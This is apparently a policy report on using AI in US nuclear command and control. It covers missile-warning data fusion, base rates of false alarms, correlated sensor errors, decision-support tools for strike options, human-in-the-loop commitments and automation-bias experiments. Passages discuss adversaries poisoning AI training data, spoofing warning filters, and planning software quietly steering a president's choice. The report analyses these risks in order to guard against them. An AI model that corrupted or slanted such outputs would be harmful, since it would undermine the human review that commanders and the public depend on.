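| Delay from arrival of data to display or query | 5 seconds at most; 2 seconds as the goal |
| Normal data rate | About 20 to 30 megabytes a minute |
| Peak data rate | Up to about 5 gigabytes a minute |
| Explanation | Confidence scores, visible reasoning and a record of where data came from |
| Output for people | Visual displays for frontline operators |
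| Output for machines | Fast data links that drive automated command-and-control workflows |

The normal rate of thirty megabytes a minute is about that of one compressed high-definition video stream, far too little for raw images from a constellation of satellites. At that rate, the engine would probably receive mostly finished tracks and reports from systems such as FORGE, and any mistakes in them would carry over into its output. The peak rate is at least 160 times higher. A large attack could cause such a surge, so testers would need to measure delay and accuracy at the peak, when both matter most. DIU gives preference to products that have kept delay under two seconds at the peak rate.

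The solicitation does not mention NC3. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, describes the project as missile defense, and the time limits support that reading. The difference between five seconds and two can determine whether an interceptor has time to reach its target, but it hardly affects a president with 15 minutes to decide. Agahi, however, discusses the project in the context of nuclear early warning, and as with other shared systems, its output could reach officers who assess nuclear warnings.

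In that case, the output meant for machines would need the most scrutiny. DIU wants alerts that can support an analyst who takes part in each decision, a person who supervises and can step in, or a fully automated process. Automatic use may be reasonable for pointing a sensor or preparing an interceptor. In nuclear warning, however, one program could act on another's alert before anyone had looked at it. General Cotton promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the decision, which would seem to require a person to review any such alert before it shaped what the president heard.

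Companies had until September 24 to respond, and DIU would have them demonstrate their products in an unclassified test environment. A successful prototype could lead directly to a production contract without further competition.

### How much one alert is worth

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when real attacks are extremely rare. Suppose a sensor and its software record 1,000 harmless events a year that could be mistaken for an attack, and misclassify 1 in 1,000 of them, producing one false alarm a year on average. If the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and the sensor would certainly detect it, there would be one real alert every 1,000 years on average, or one for every 1,000 false alarms.

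The chance that a given alert is real is the rate of real alerts divided by the rate of all alerts:

0.001 ÷ (1 + 0.001) ≈ 0.1 percent

In a hypothetical example, a detector correctly classifies 99.9 percent of harmless events, but attacks are so rare that about 999 of every 1,000 alerts are false. In general, the rarer attacks are, the less likely any single alert is to be real.

If a second sensor has the same error rate and its errors are independent of the first's, the chance that both mistake the same harmless event for an attack is 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 1,000, or one in a million. With 1,000 events a year, that produces 0.001 false double alerts a year, the same as the rate of real ones. When both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real is therefore about 50 percent, roughly 500 times higher than with one sensor.

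The result also depends on political context. If a severe crisis raised the yearly chance of attack to 1 in 100, agreement between the two sensors would mean a 91 percent chance that the attack was real. Officers are right to take a warning more seriously in a crisis, but a false alarm is also more dangerous then, because people have good reason to believe it.

Requiring two sensors to agree also increases the chance of missing an attack. If each sensor independently missed one attack in ten, both would detect only 81 percent of attacks. Waiting for agreement also delays the warning, because a radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. Saltini and colleagues write that the United States triggers an alert only after two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. This rule probably determines when officers treat a warning as confirmed, since they hold early conferences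 to assess incomplete evidence. Taken literally, it would prevent any alert during the early minutes, when only satellites can detect the launch.

The same arithmetic applies to the confidence scores that DIU wants. If a detector learned from equal numbers of missiles and harmless objects, a score of 0.97 may correctly mean a 97 percent chance of a missile for a track drawn from that mix. In the stream that Sodders describes, with 1,200 false tracks for each real one, the same score would mean a chance of less than 3 percent. Developers can correct for this by adjusting the scores to the real mix. Testers can check the correction by collecting all the tracks that scored about 0.97 and counting how many were missiles. Even then, the score would give the chance that an object is a missile, not the chance that the United States is under attack.

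### How fusion can remove the second check

The increase from 0.1 to 50 percent depends on the two sensors making unrelated mistakes. Data fusion, which combines reports from several sensors into one estimate, can violate this condition even when the satellites and radars work properly. The table keeps the earlier assumptions and changes only how often the second sensor repeats a false alarm from the first.

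| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that the second repeats | False double alerts per year | Chance that a double alert is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent) | 0.001 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 1% |
| All | 1 | 0.1% |

Even a small overlap in the causes of false alarms removes most of the benefit of a second sensor. If one false alarm in ten has a cause that affects both sensors, the second adds little evidence that an attack is real, although the screen still shows two confirmations.

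Such an overlap can arise in several ways. Engineers may use a satellite's report to tell a radar where to search, and make the radar's software accept weaker echoes in that patch of sky. The radar is then more likely to confirm a false satellite report. Fusion software may also count one observation twice, for example by treating an intelligence report based on the satellite track as a separate source. And if developers train the satellite and radar models on examples from the same simulator, both models may learn the same error.

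Using the same supplier for satellites and radars could also expose both to the same failure. In August 2026 Firefly Aerospace (2026), by then SciTec's owner, announced that SciTec had won a $93.7 million agreement to create a common design for digitizing ground-based radars. The announcement does not say that the work includes AI or shares code with FORGE. But SciTec now works on both the satellites' software and radar modernization, so the Space Force has reason to check whether the two share components.

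The US false alarms of 1979 and 1980 show that having separate sensors does little to protect against faults in the machines that gather and pass on their reports. No satellite or radar had reported an attack in either case. The training tape in 1979 and the failed chip in 1980 affected those machines, where a single fault could affect everything that commanders saw.

Officers avoided disaster partly because they could check with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no attack. Crews using a modern fusion engine should be able to make the same check. They would need a separate display of what each sensor detected before fusion, on equipment that does not depend on the engine, and enough practice to read it quickly. DIU's requirement for a record of where data came from would help, provided the record shows when two reports share an origin.

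To find these problems, testers have to run both sensors' software on the same harmless events and count how often they fail together, because testing each separately would miss them. If each is wrong once in 1,000 events and their errors are independent, both should be wrong together once in a million. Several joint failures in 100,000 trials would be strong evidence of a common cause. The tests also need to cover the whole warning chain, including deliberately broken chips and misplaced exercise data, because a test of detection alone would not have revealed either of the historical false alarms.

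### Training for an attack that has never happened

Developers have no recording of a nuclear missile attack on the United States. Their real tracking data comes from events such as weapons tests, space launches and regional wars. This data shows what a rocket looks like as it climbs, but not what hundreds of simultaneous launches would look like while an enemy was attacking the satellites. A model may therefore perform very well in routine use and still fail during a nuclear attack.

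Simulation can fill some of the gap, and DIU favors companies that can generate or use synthetic data. Engineers can simulate a salvo from any place, in any weather, as often as they like. But a model can learn the peculiarities of the simulator, such as exhaust plumes that are slightly too smooth, and then do badly on real launches. Testers should reserve data from real launches for testing, even though this leaves fewer real examples for training.

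Synthetic attack data could also reach live screens, as realistic exercise data did in 1979. Training an AI system might require thousands of simulated attacks, many designed to be hard to distinguish from real ones. Developers would have to keep these on separate equipment or give them labels that no later program could remove.

GAO describes traditional missiles as easy to follow because powerful boosters launch them on predictable paths. Hypersonic weapons fly at least five times the speed of sound, spend most of their flight inside the atmosphere and can maneuver, which hides their target. A filter that learned to associate real missiles with high ballistic arcs might reject such a weapon as a false track. Stengel said that developers would have to add new foreign weapons to the training scenarios, but they can do so only after someone has observed or at least modeled the weapons. A safer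 design would add a third category, "unlike anything in training", and send those tracks to a person. This would create extra work because unusual clouds would also fall into that category.

New US sensors can cause similar problems. The next infrared satellites should be more sensitive than those in service, so the same fire or launch may look different in their images. GAO reported in July 2026 that the first satellite had been ready since January but would not launch before October. Developers can use ground tests and simulations until then, but they need data from orbit to know how well a model trained on the old satellites' data works with the new one. The Space Force could run the model alongside the existing software for some months and compare their results, without showing crews the model's alerts.

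Decoys make it harder to judge the size of an attack. In space there is almost no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, so a balloon and a warhead released together follow nearly the same path. Software has to look for smaller differences in temperature, shape or wobble. Saltini and her co-authors expect AI to help by combining data from several sensors, and some missile defense radars already use algorithms to pick out the warhead. The distinction is critical for interceptors. It matters less for warning, because fifty incoming objects are an attack even if only ten are warheads, but the number of warheads may affect what commanders think the enemy intends and which responses they prepare.

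Deliberate deception is harder to test for than any of these, because error rates measured on clouds and fires are a poor guide to how a filter would perform against an opponent looking for mistakes. An attacker who knew how the filter worked might design a launch to resemble the tracks it rejects. Someone who wanted to cause a false alarm might launch rockets that imitate an attack. A third country might try to have its own missile blamed on another country, which matters because DIU wants the engine to assign events to particular actors. Network intruders might achieve the same effects by altering the data.

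Using two different types of sensor makes a missile warning system harder to deceive. A heat source that fools an infrared satellite does not produce the radar echo of a missile in flight, so a deceiver has to create two false signals that match in time and place. Fusion software that relies too heavily on one source would lose much of this protection. The Pentagon could test for this weakness by having a separate team try to fool the complete system, first with no inside knowledge and then with a copy of the model, and recording whether operators looking at the original sensor data notice what the software missed.

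## Preparing options for the president and commanders

The president needs to know his options once officers judge a warning credible, and also in a crisis before anyone has launched anything. STRATCOM prepares many of these options, and its last two commanders have both said that AI could help. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, expects AI's role in nuclear command to grow first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools.

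### What the commanders have said

In his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* that October, General Cotton said STRATCOM was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for complex situations in which time is short. Three weeks later, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, he imagined the president telling him what to do, according to the transcript, *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024). Cotton wanted to ask for "a couple of minutes" rather than "a couple of hours" to work out how to do it and return with some options.

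Cotton told the CSIS audience that he meant planning, not decision making. He named two tasks that AI could speed up: handling intelligence and surveillance products, and checking the status of his own forces. Neither produces a strike option, so it is unclear how much of the reduction from hours to minutes he expected to come from AI. He also said he had written a document on what his command may and may not do with AI, but did not describe its rules.

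Such tools might arrive slowly, judging by Cotton's October speech. He said STRATCOM still struggled to use all its data, because the sources came in different formats and new software took a long time to be approved for military networks. He also asked for research into "cascading effects" of AI models and into AI entering nuclear decisions indirectly.

In 2026, Admiral Correll spoke in general terms about decision-support and wargaming tools. GovCIO Media adds only that the wargaming systems would quickly model missions. Correll also said that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would spot them, and that it would not replace people for key decisions.

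Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that advanced AI is already being integrated into NC3. They cite, among other evidence, OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. This is weak evidence about AI's use in planning, because the laboratories design and maintain weapons, while STRATCOM plans how to use them.

### Four jobs that "decision support" can mean

"Preparing options" covers at least four tasks, which differ in how much the software must generate and how easily a planner can catch its mistakes.

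| Job | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing intelligence and force status | Intelligence reports, imagery, readiness data from missile, bomber and submarine forces | A short account of what the enemy is doing and which US forces are ready |
| Retrieving prepared options | The president's aim, the library of existing plans, current force status | A short list of plans that fit the aim and that forces can still carry out |
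| Building new options | An aim, a target database, available weapons, limits set by the president | Draft strike plans with timing, expected damage and risks |
| Modeling an adversary's response | A proposed US action, assumptions about the enemy's leaders, goals and forces | Possible reactions, perhaps with probabilities |

Software without modern AI already helps prepare options for the president and commanders. According to Saltini and colleagues, who inferred parts of their account from open sources, automated systems track the readiness of nuclear forces without anyone having to poll the units, and programs in the command centers present options and their consequences under time pressure.

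A count of ready missiles should come straight from the readiness database, because a language model could only add errors to it. A model could be more useful for summarizing written reports that nobody has time to read. Cotton complained to the CSIS audience about terabytes of data that "would otherwise hit the floor". The model could select the passages relevant to a question, group those about the same event and draft a paragraph that links every statement to its source.

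The planner would open the sources linked to any statement that could change the decision, then search separately for reports that support a different conclusion. Suppose three reports describe mobile missiles leaving their base, and a fourth shows that they leave every October for an exercise. A summary of only the first three would be accurate but badly misleading, because it would omit the evidence that the movement may be routine.

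Retrieval software only has to find the right plans among those that people have already written and checked. A language model could turn a request such as "hit the base that launched this, but nothing near a city" into search terms. Fixed rules would then remove plans whose weapons are no longer available. The screen should show the stored text of each plan rather than the model's paraphrase.

The main danger is that the software omits a suitable plan. If three plans fit the request and the software has a 95 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others, about one list in seven would lack at least one of them (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 percent). A planner could guard against this by scanning a complete index of the plans that gives the reason for each rejection.

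**Building.** To build a new option, planners match weapons to targets. Ten weapons and ten targets, one weapon each, allow about 3.6 million pairings before anyone considers timing. Ordinary optimization software can search these for the plan with the highest total value, counting each target's value times the chance of destroying it. If one weapon destroys a target with probability *p*, then *n* independent weapons destroy it with probability:

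1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 80 percent, a second weapon raises the chance of destroying the target to 96 percent, a gain of 16 points. Using that weapon on an equally vulnerable target that no other weapon covers would gain 80 points. Because the program weighs these gains by the values people have assigned to the targets, it will assign a second weapon to the first target only if that target is rated at more than five times the value of the uncovered one.

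Machine learning could keep the target database current, for example by finding a launcher that has moved. A language model could translate the president's limits into constraints for the optimizer, but this is riskier because "avoid the capital" might become an exclusion zone of 10 kilometers or of 100. Planners would need to read every constraint back in plain words and have a separately written program recalculate ranges, timing and casualties. They would also have to look for problems the optimizer was not programmed to avoid, such as a missile flying over Russia on its way to North Korea, which Russian officers might mistake for an attack on their own country.

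**Modeling an adversary.** The fullest public proposal for this comes from Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, an article first published by RealClear Defense, imagines the United States destroying a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. In his invented example, a model gives these chances for China's response:

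- 68 percent: large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan
- 20 percent: no response
- 10 percent: a nuclear strike on the US base in Guam
- 2 percent: a nuclear strike on Hawaii

Peters lists the inputs such a model would need, including profiles of individual Chinese leaders, China's assumed objectives and the forces on all sides, but he does not explain how the model would turn them into percentages. One plausible method is to have language models play the leaders, simulate the crisis 1,000 times with small variations and count how often each outcome occurs. If 100 runs ended with a nuclear strike on Guam, the display would show a 10 percent chance of that outcome.

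That figure would describe the model's behavior, which may differ from China's. Testers can check a missile detector's scores against past tracks, but no comparable record exists for nuclear crises between the United States and China. Peters argues that if AI can predict an adversary's reactions better than people can, it is irresponsible not to use it, but nobody has enough cases to establish that it can. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From? We Don't Know* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed states.

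A planner can still test how much the result depends on the model's assumptions. If the estimated chance of a nuclear response ranges from 2 to 30 percent depending on which profile of the Chinese leader the model uses, the planner should report that range. Specialists playing the adversary could also write down their own predictions before seeing the model's. They might notice that the list above omits a cyberattack, a blockade of Taiwan and an attack on US ships.

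The wargaming tools that Correll mentioned may be easier to test, at least in part. Modeling a mission can mean calculating whether bombers have enough fuel or how many would get past air defenses, and exercises provide some data on both. Full wargames with people are slow. In *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk describe a Naval War College game with more than 700 participants that ran for nine 20-hour days. The college used computer simulation to decide combat outcomes and tried out AI tools to analyze the game during play. Software alone could replay a simpler version overnight, but it would leave out the human choices that the game was meant to study.

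### Adaptive nuclear planning

The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review calls the planning function of NC3 "adaptive nuclear planning", which means revising targets and the forces assigned to them as the situation changes. This involves both retrieving old options and building new ones.

Saltini and colleagues describe targeting as a cycle. New reconnaissance goes into a database of targets. Software ranks the targets by threat, importance and current position, and may propose assigning some of them to a different submarine or bomber. Officers review the data behind the proposed changes, then approve or override them. The new targeting data goes out to the forces, and after a strike, images of the damage start the cycle again.

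The paper predicts that AI tools will continuously generate and rerank strike options. This is its interpretation of the word "adaptive", which does not necessarily imply AI, since STRATCOM can already adapt an option to a crisis. Continuous reranking would make the options harder to check. A planner who approved a list at noon might find a different one on the screen at 12:05. A safer design would freeze and number each approved version and show later changes separately, so that the president and STRATCOM could be sure they were discussing the same plan.

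### An incoming missile attack

The benefit of faster planning depends on what else takes up the time available. The following illustrative timeline assumes a 30-minute missile flight and a president who wants to be able to launch the land-based missiles before warheads reach them.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | What planning software could save |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Satellites detect the launch | Nothing |
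| 2–12 | Officers assess the warning, radars confirm it and leaders join a conference | Little, because staff can look up prepared options meanwhile |
| 12–15 | STRATCOM briefs the president on his options | Perhaps two of the three minutes |
| 15–25 | The president asks questions and decides | Some of the wait for answers |
| 25–30 | Staff send the order, crews check it and missiles leave | Nothing |

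In this example, cutting the briefing from three minutes to one gives the president 12 minutes to think instead of ten. That is useful, but software cannot lengthen the missiles' flight time. If a submarine fired from closer in, with a 12-minute flight, and assessing the attack and sending the order each took five minutes, the president would have only two minutes to think even if the briefing were instant.

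Neither attack would leave time for Cotton's two-hour job. A president who had to decide before impact would have to use a plan that existed when the missiles took off. Software that could draft a new plan in two minutes would remove that limit, and it would be very tempting to use because a new plan might fit the attack better than any in the library. But the new plan would also have been checked less than any nuclear plan a president had seen before. Planners could get much of the benefit at less risk by using the software in peacetime to build many more variants, then checking them without time pressure, leaving only retrieval for the crisis.

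TWZ notes that many options are available only within certain time windows. A retrieval tool could show when each one expires. But showing countdowns would bias the choice toward the options that expire first, which in a missile attack are those that use the land-based missiles.

The president could also wait until after the first strike to respond. Submarines at sea would probably survive it, and the missiles' flight time would no longer limit the time to decide. Staff would then have to work out which forces remained, which targets still mattered and what the enemy might do next. Planning software could save hours if it still worked. Cotton said STRATCOM plans for intelligence operations before, during and after a nuclear exchange. An AI tool for use after an exchange would have to run on an aircraft or in a mobile command post, with few reports coming in and no link to a distant data center.

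### A slower regional crisis

In a regional war, planning can take much of the available time. Suppose the United States and China have been fighting with conventional weapons for a week.

On the eighth day, the president considers attacking a naval base, and planners have until the next morning to consider how China might respond. On the ninth, Chinese mobile missiles leave their known positions, making several prepared options outdated. On the tenth, China uses a single nuclear weapon against a US base. At two that afternoon, the president asks for responses that will not widen the war and calls a meeting for six.

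If a new option takes two hours to build and another hour to check, STRATCOM can complete one round before the meeting. If software cuts the building time to five minutes, STRATCOM can complete three rounds, even if each check still takes an hour. Planners might find in the first round that an option would kill too many civilians, replace a weapon in the second, and add a non-nuclear option in the third.

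In this example, the software makes building options 24 times faster but the whole job less than three times faster, because people still do the checking. An answer in "a couple of minutes" is therefore possible only if planners do the checking beforehand, leave it to other software or skip it. It is unclear from Cotton's example which of these he had in mind.

Peters would also use AI at this point. In his second example, the president orders a nuclear strike in response to China's first use of nuclear weapons, and the commander asks a model which option is most likely to end the war and which is most likely to provoke full-scale nuclear retaliation. Peters wants commanders to treat the result as "a single input". In a slow crisis, they would at least have time to compare the model's answer with the views of China specialists and find out why the two differ.

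The opponent also has more time. Hays's hypothetical crisis in Europe begins with months of cyberattacks, including attempts to poison AI training data. An attacker who could not corrupt a planning tool in 30 minutes might do so over several months, for instance by planting false reports that a harmless site houses missiles.

### What conventional planning tools can do

The best public evidence of what is technically possible comes from conventional forces, not from nuclear planning.

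Summaries and a shared picture of the battlefield are already in operational use. The Maven Smart System, the data platform that grew out of Project Maven, has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyze data, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). NATO announced in August 2026 that its own version had reached full operational capability. *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) reports that NATO headquarters had used it in exercises to follow events and support the decision cycle. Replacing many systems with one saves staff from reconciling them by hand, but it also removes a chance to notice when they disagree.

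Tools that propose targets are at an earlier or less certain stage. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, June 2026) describes software built from AI agents and reports continuing concerns about how the military would govern them. The "within seconds" goal covers producing the options but not checking them. At a Washington hearing that September, critics warned that AI targeting might outpace the people who have to authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

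US Space Command's trial in November 2025 is the most fully described. *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) reports that more than 70 leaders met to work on the command's campaign order for 2026. An organizer called the process "AI generated, human curated". Staff first collected the doctrine, manuals and procedures that the AI tools would draw on. Four teams then worked with three different tools, switching tools on the second day, and staff verified the output.

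Each team had to plan from a different point of view. The first planned for Space Command supporting other commands, the second for other commands supporting Space Command, the third for operations with allies, and the fourth for joint work with cyber and special forces. The second team produced the most options. The published account does not include the number of errors the staff found or an estimate of how the teams would have done without AI. The account describes a test of whether staff can work this way on a plan for a whole year, which is a different task from advising a president by telephone.

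In independent tests of Thunderforge, a Defense Innovation Unit program for conventional planning, planning teams reportedly finished their mission analysis 36 percent faster, with results at least as good as those of control groups. The figure comes from a weaker source, *Media Monitor* (2026), which is an aggregator's summary of a Breaking Defense item promoting an eBook by the AI company Scale AI. If "faster" means 36 percent less time, a two-hour job would take about 77 minutes. According to the same item, AI agents can build a simulation scenario in hours instead of weeks, so some parts of planning may speed up much more than others.

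### How a list of options can steer the choice

A president with better options may be less likely to make a terrible choice. If staff have time to prepare only two responses, a large nuclear strike and a small one, the discussion will tend to be about how large a strike to order. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Stratcom focuses on nuclear triad modernization* reports that Cotton wanted the president to have a wider range of options in all phases of a conflict, including conventional hypersonic missiles, cyber operations and space capabilities. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's account of his October speech, *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024), AI would give leaders more "decision space".

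In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, discussed the possibility that better data and decision support may simply make escalation faster and less transparent. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI could amplify leaders' cognitive blind spots, overwhelm them with information and speed up escalation. Offering more options makes the information overload worse. A president cannot weigh 40 plans in ten minutes, so a person or a system has to shorten the list, which settles part of the decision in advance.

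Ranking the plans is the most visible way a program can influence the choice between them. Suppose a program scores each plan by the percentage of military targets it destroys, minus a penalty for every thousand civilian deaths. Plan A destroys 90 percent of the targets and kills 40,000 civilians, while Plan B destroys 70 percent and kills 5,000.

| Penalty per 1,000 deaths | Plan A | Plan B | Ranked first |
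|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 67.5 | A |
| 0.6 | 66 | 67 | B |

A change of 0.1 in the penalty, a setting the president has never heard of, reverses the order of the plans, although they differ by 35,000 lives. In a trained model, the penalty might not exist as a separate number that someone could inspect. It would be safer to show the president the damage and the deaths and let him weigh them.

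Wording has a similar effect. "Destroys 90 percent of the launchers" and "leaves five launchers able to fire" can describe the same attack on 50 launchers, but the second sounds much less like a solution. Calling a strike "limited" describes what the United States intends, but the other side may see it differently. Cotton told the CSIS audience that when a president accepts a risk, the commander's job is to tell him truthfully what he will not get. Software could help commanders do this by listing what each option would fail to achieve next to what it is expected to achieve.

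The AI Frontiers essay *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders are confident people who would not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. This is a good answer to the fear that a president would obey a recommendation, but a weak one to the risk that the software would leave out an option, because a president cannot consider an option he never sees. His judgment also depends on the summaries and predictions he has just read, which the same software may have written.

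Human staff also steer presidents, since officers choose which plans to bring and how to describe them, and have habits and loyalties of their own. It is therefore fairer to compare AI with the present staff than with a neutral list of options. Software could improve on the staff by always including conventional responses and the choice to wait, which a hurried officer might skip. But a president can ask an officer why an option is missing, and another officer may object. If every headquarters uses the same tool, all of them may leave out the same option, and nobody in the conference will know to ask for it.

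Before relying on such a tool, STRATCOM could test how it affects the options planners produce. It could give several planning staffs the same imagined crisis, let half of them use the software, and compare their lists. The kinds of options, their order, and how often the final list included waiting or a conventional response would matter more than the number of options.

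## Reviewing machine advice under time pressure

However carefully STRATCOM tests a planning tool, someone will have to decide during a crisis whether to believe its output. Officials who propose AI for NC3 usually add that a person will make the decision. Their promises differ in scope, and officials could keep the narrowest one even if software had written everything the president read.

### What officials promise

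General Gebara and General Neuman described the person's job differently at the 2025 panel that TWZ reported. The October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, goes further than either general.

| Source | What a person must do | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gebara | The president decides whether to use a nuclear weapon | Who or what prepares the warnings and options he sees |
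| Neuman | Someone makes sure that "the data that's being transmitted is exactly right" | Whether the conclusions drawn from correct data are right |
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | A human stays "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Which actions are critical, and what the person must be able to check |

Suppose a submarine launches a missile in the North Pacific, and a program working from accurate sensor data attributes it to the wrong country. This error wouldn't break Gebara's promise, because the president still decides, or Neuman's, because the data is right. The posture review goes further and requires a human in the loop, because attributing a launch clearly informs the president's decision. But an officer could meet that requirement by glancing at the attribution and clicking "accept".

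A person looking at the same corrupted data as the machine can't tell whether its output is sound unless he also has an uncorrupted source. This weakens Neuman's argument for having a person there, which was that if the data is corrupted, "we have no way of actually determining" whether the output is sound.

TWZ summarizes the panel's position as keeping humans "in or at least on the loop". A person on the loop watches an automatic process, which continues unless that person stops it in time. When other programs act on an alert within seconds, this is a much weaker safeguard than requiring approval first.

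The United States has made similar promises abroad. In August 2022, it joined Britain and France in promising human control over actions that inform or execute nuclear decisions. In November 2024, the United States and China agreed only that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call the agreement with China a valuable first step.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. The United Nations lists the United States, Britain, France and Russia among those voting against. The US vote does not show that Washington has dropped its own promise. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the resolution also encouraged states to explore the dangers of AI in NC3 together. A government could object to that part and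 still keep a person in the loop.

### Which promises still apply

The 2022 posture review has no formal successor. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, who told senators in March 2026 that the administration would not conduct a new one. He also praised the declaratory policy of President Trump's first term, which predates the 2022 wording. By August the Pentagon was conducting a less formal "nuclear strategy review", according to the association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026).

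General Cotton repeated the human-in-the-loop wording to Congress in 2025, after the administration that wrote it had left office. It is unclear whether the strategy review will keep the wording.

Congress has put a narrower promise into law. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an unofficial copy of the enacted text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, has two parts. The first is a "sense of Congress", an opinion with no legal force. In it, Congress sees AI as an opportunity to strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient, and urges care to keep AI from making strategic weapons easier to compromise. The second is the policy on nuclear safeguards described earlier, which covers how the weapons function, the validation of orders and "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

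The list includes executing a decision but not informing one, so a program that attributed a launch to the wrong country would probably not violate the section. The section also creates no penalty, reporting duty or limit on spending.

The AI policy probably still applies, since its text contains no expiry date. The following year's defense act became law on December 18, 2025, and the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* mentions no change to the policy. That is only weak evidence that the policy is unchanged, because the article covers only selected provisions.

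In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 act with a stricter rule, which would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the draft would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, whereas a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed its own version of the act by mid-October, but the two chambers still had to agree on a text.

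Governments may also see an advantage in promising less human control. In a 2025 survey experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz, which Payne cites in the study described below, nuclear threats backed by automated systems seemed more credible because they left people less control.

### How advice can shape a human decision

In March 2026 STRATCOM's commander said that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help to interpret "vast data streams". Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, quotes this in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The statement is firmer than Admiral Correll's remarks that August about what AI "can" do, because it describes present use. It does not establish that the data streams include nuclear warning data.

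An officer who receives software's interpretation of sensor data can make two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on bad advice, for example by reporting an attack because the screen shows one. An error of omission is failing to act because the software gave no alert. Omissions are harder to notice because there is no recommendation to question. To catch one, the officer would have to watch the original sensor data, and one reason to buy the software is to save him that work.

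More accurate software can increase automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a research review that found more automation bias among people whose tool was constantly accurate than among people whose tool's accuracy varied. If a tool is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, an officer who sees 20 outputs per shift will encounter an error about once every 50 shifts. The checks he makes in between will find nothing, which gives him less reason to keep checking carefully.

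If checking a machine's claim takes four minutes and the conference starts in two, the officer can only pass the claim on or hold it back without reviewing it. A president may then have ten minutes to consider an option that nobody examined for more than one minute. Kimball warns that speed may weaken human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it.

Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures can require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. An officer who follows such a procedure is obeying orders, so training officers to be more skeptical would not solve the problem.

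### Experiments on people

Kahn and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on automation bias with military participants. In May 2025 they asked 236 West Point cadets to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each cadet did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a limit of seven or ten seconds per round. In most rounds the cadet gave an answer, then received advice that the survey attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

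They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). That survey found that people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much, a pattern like the overconfidence of beginners.

In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and members of the public in 9.0 percent. These figures include trials in which the advice was right. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and members of the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for skill, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

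Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than overreliance. This figure is probably too high, because they counted advice as followed only if the participant changed an answer to match it. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions ≈ 524). Many cadets counted as rejecting correct advice had therefore probably given the right answer already.

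Cadets in the survey switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The description made little difference to the young people in the public sample. Trained users may therefore make good use of an honest statement about how well a tool has performed, which is encouraging for nuclear command.

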